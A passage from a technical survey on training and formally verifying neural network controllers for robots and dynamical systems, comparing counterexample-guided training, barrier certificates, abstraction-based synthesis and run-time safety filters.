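A counterexample is a state or trajectory that violates the specification. In *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019) train a network to imitate a model predictive controller and then search for runs in which the network fails. The search simulates a run, finds the point where it comes closest to violating the specification, and uses gradients to shift the starting state so that the next run comes closer. The model predictive controller then supplies better control inputs for the states on failed runs, and training continues on the old and new data together.

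The procedure succeeded for 44 of 50 combinations of trajectory and network. The other six still had failures after 25 rounds. Success means only that the search found no more counterexamples. For ten quadrotor networks, the gradient search found between 7 and 47 failures each, while 250 random starting states revealed none. But for one car network, random sampling found two failures and the gradient search found none.

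Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, replace the search with a verifier that either finds a violation or proves that there is none. To avoid following trajectories over many steps, they train a second network V as a certificate. For numbers α > β and ε > 0, it must satisfy three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state.
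- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.
- V(x) − V(x') ≥ ε at every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β.

The third condition keeps V below β until the system reaches the goal, so the system cannot enter an unsafe state on the way. If V has a lower bound, it cannot decrease forever, so the system must eventually reach the goal.

For the two-cell example with u = 0.9 in A and u = 0.6 in B, one certificate is V(x) = 4 − x in A, B and the goal, and V(x) = 10 elsewhere, with β = 3, α = 10 and ε = 0.6. V jumps at x = 1, where cell A touches the obstacle, and a ReLU network cannot represent the jump because it is continuous. Mandal and colleagues solve such problems by filtering, in which the program assigns fixed values of V in the goal and the unsafe region and uses the network only elsewhere. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, and the remaining conditions are easier to learn.

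Training adjusts the controller and the certificate together until the loss is zero. The verifier, Marabou, then looks for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, the program adds several nearby states to the data and resumes training, so that the network learns the right behavior around that state instead of memorizing one point.

The test task was spacecraft docking with a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target. Controllers trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did not reliably stay within that limit. One with two layers of 32 neurons docked in all 4,000 test runs but stayed safe in only 5% of them. Mandal and colleagues tested the counterexample loop on five starting regions, from [−1, 1] to [−5, 5] in both position coordinates, with five attempts at each and a limit of 12 hours. Unfiltered certificates succeeded in one of the 25 attempts, while filtered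 ones succeeded for regions up to [−3, 3].

Larger regions required several controllers in sequence. Each new controller only has to bring the system into the region covered by the previous certificate, where the previous controller takes over. With five stages, the proof extended to [−11, 11], more than 13 times the area of [−3, 3], after about 5.7 hours. Like the sets Λ_k, these regions grow outward from the goal, but each comes with a proof about an actual network. The proof does not give a useful bound on arrival time, though. The experiments used ε = 10⁻⁷, so a decrease of 1 in V could take ten million steps.

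### Alternating with verification on an abstraction

*Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers* (van der Velden, 2020), a Delft thesis, combines reinforcement learning with a finite model. The network receives a rounded state, so it applies one control input per cell, as in BBReach. After some training, a program over-approximates the successors of every cell under the control input the network currently chooses there. For a task with a goal, the program then runs the strict backward search from the goal cells, with the network's choice as the only input allowed in each cell. The search yields the winning set, the cells from which the network provably completes the task. Further training then starts from the losing cells.

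Van der Velden compared the networks with SCOTS, a tool that searches all control inputs on the same grid. The percentages are shares of all cells.

| Task | Winning set, network | Winning set, SCOTS | Time, network | Time, SCOTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket, reach a region | 76.8% | 76.8% | 2,842 s | 179 s |
| Two-input linear system, stay in a region | 25.5% | 25.5% | 2,328 s | 99 s |
| Voltage converter, reach a region | 92.8% | 93.6% | 1,394 s | 380 s |
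| Unicycle, reach a region | 79.5% | 93.7% | 5,612 s | 136 s |

On the unicycle, the network took about 40 times as long and missed 15% of the states from which a controller on this grid could succeed. Its advantage is its size of 977 bytes, compared with 43,664 for the compressed table from SCOTS. But a user who also needs to know where the guarantee holds must store the winning set, which takes another 52,432 bytes in the same compressed format.

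### Why the loops may not end

ReachECO terminates because each repair rules out one of finitely many controllers. A neural network has infinitely many possible weights, and adding a counterexample to its training data does not rule any of them out. Training may fit the new point poorly, or fit it well but change the output elsewhere. There may also be infinitely many counterexamples close together, and Chaudhury and colleagues note that it is unclear which points to add and how many.

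The task may be impossible because no controller can succeed from some of the starting states. The verifier would then report failures in every round, and the reports would not show whether the task is impossible or training is slow. A backward search over all inputs, like the one in SCOTS, at least shows which cells are worth training on.

Van der Velden acknowledges that the alternating method gives less assurance of a useful controller than a full search does. An unfinished run still has some value, because the winning set after each round is valid for the network at that point. By contrast, the loop used by Mandal and colleagues proves nothing about the full starting region until no counterexamples remain.

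Training on sets of states could remove many counterexamples at once. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains and verifies a certificate at the same time by applying its conditions to sets of states, represented as intervals and zonotopes. If a condition is satisfied for a set, it holds for every state in that set.

### Correcting the control input at run time

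It is also possible to leave the network alone and check each control input before the system executes it. Krasowski and colleagues divide such methods into three groups:

- Replacement executes a different safe input if the proposed one fails the check. It can come from a backup controller or a random draw.
- Projection executes the safe input closest to the proposed one.
- Masking allows the network to choose only among safe inputs.

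All of them need an invariant set, in which every state has an input that keeps the system inside. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, this set was a polytope Cx ≤ q, and the possible next states under a given input formed a zonotope with center p and matrix G. The input is safe if

Cp + |CG|·1 ≤ q,

where 1 is a vector of ones and the bars replace each entry with its absolute value. The second term is the furthest that the disturbance can push the state toward each face of the polytope. The safe cells of an abstraction could serve the same purpose.

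The benchmark used a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Krasowski and colleagues trained controllers with five reinforcement learning algorithms, using ten random seeds for each. None of the filtered controllers violated the safety condition, even during training, while the unfiltered ones still violated it after training had converged. Filtering did not slow down learning, and the filtered controllers performed better at the start.

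Replacement gave the highest average reward on the quadrotor and intervened less often than projection. The two-cell example suggests why. Suppose inputs can range from −1 to 1 and the network proposes u = −0.5 at x = 1.2, which would move the state into the obstacle. Projection makes the smallest safe change, to just above −0.2, and leaves the state barely outside the obstacle, where almost half of all inputs are unsafe. Replacing the input with u = 0.9 from a backup controller moves the state to 2.1, where every input is safe. Krasowski and colleagues observed the same effect in their experiments, and small numerical errors sometimes left the projection without a solution.

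Deducting a fixed amount from the reward for each intervention helped both methods. It produced the highest rewards and the fewest interventions, and the average reward exceeded that of the unfiltered controllers. Without the deduction, training does little to discourage unsafe inputs, because the filter prevents their consequences. These results come from two stabilization tasks, so they are weak evidence about which method works best for steering around obstacles. Masking also gave mixed results on the quadrotor, partly because the version for continuous inputs works well only if the safe inputs roughly form a box.

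Like the safe family, the filter requires a model that covers the real system's behavior. It must also run fast enough to check every input. The guarantee comes from the filter, so a network that rarely triggers it after training may still be unsafe without it. Weight projection, by contrast, builds the constraint into the network.

| Approach | Guarantee | When it becomes available | Need for a model | Safe without a filter? |
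|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight projection (Sun and Shoukry) | proof of safety from all safe cells | before training, for any network that ends with a projection | to build the safe family | yes |
| Backward reachable sets (Xu and colleagues) | probability of success for a new run | after training, from test runs | for the sets and the loss | probably, but without proof |
| Differentiable reachability (Chaudhury and colleagues) | proof for a starting set and a time limit | when the computed boxes meet the specification | for the boxes | yes, if the check succeeds |
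| Counterexample search (Clavière and colleagues) | none | never | for the expert and the search | unknown |
| Counterexamples from a verifier (Mandal and colleagues) | proof of safety and arrival from a starting region | when the loop ends | for the certificate | yes, if the loop ends |
| Training alternated with an abstraction (van der Velden) | proof from the winning set | after each round | for the successor sets | yes, within the winning set |
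| Run-time correction (Krasowski and colleagues) | proof of safety from an invariant set | as soon as the filter is in place, including during training | for the filter | no |
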